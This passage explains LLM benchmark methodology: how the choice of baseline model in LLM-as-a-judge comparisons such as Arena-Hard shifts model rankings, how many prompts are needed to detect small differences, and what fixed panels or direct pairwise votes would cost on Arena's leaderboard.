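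Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters. Five AI judges compared all 231 pairs of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, making about 866,000 judgements. The researchers used each model in turn as the baseline and compared the resulting order with a Bradley–Terry ranking from all pairs.

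With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, which produced a ranking that ordered about 5 of the 231 pairs differently from the full ranking. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with about 21. The average across baselines was 11. Chance accounts for some of these differences, and the full ranking itself depends on which 22 models are in the pool, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the choice of baseline affected the results about as much as the choice of judge.

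Very strong and very weak models made the worst baselines because they got the same result against almost every other model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those prompts give no information about how the others compare. An average pair of models got different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini, the most informative baseline.

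This means that detecting small differences takes many prompts. Suppose A does better than B on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. A test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which requires a benchmark of about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the baseline or 1,010 with o3 Mini. Both exceed Arena-Hard's 750.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-strength baseline for leaderboards. But any fixed baseline becomes weak as models improve, and replacing it can reorder the whole list. A good baseline also does not ensure agreement with human voters. On average, the rankings from the 22 baselines disagreed with Arena's human ranking on about a quarter of model pairs.

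### Fixed panels and direct votes

Using a panel of several fixed opponents would make the order depend less on any one opponent. A site could rank each model by its average win rate against, say, 20 panel members, or fit Bradley–Terry scores with the panel's scores frozen. Newcomers outside the panel could not reorder the existing models unless the site refitted the panel's scores with every new vote.

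A model with 100 votes against each of the panel's 20 models would have 2,000 votes and a standard error of about 8 points. Ranking all 427 models on Arena's text board this way would take about 830,000 votes, less than a tenth of what the board already has. But the site would have to keep the panel's models running for years, and whoever chose the panel would influence the order. Companies could no longer change the order by entering more models, but they would have a reason to tune their models to beat the panel.

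Comparing two models using only the votes between them removes the effect of which other opponents they faced. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that a typical error of 3 percentage points requires about 260 decided votes per pair. Covering every pair of 427 models would then take about 24 million decided votes, but covering every pair of the ten leading models would take only 11,700. That is about three days of voting at Arena's average rate since 2023, even if 40% of votes are ties. With 260 votes per pair, large departures from the fitted scores would be visible, but there would be too few votes to order two models when one wins 51 votes in 100.
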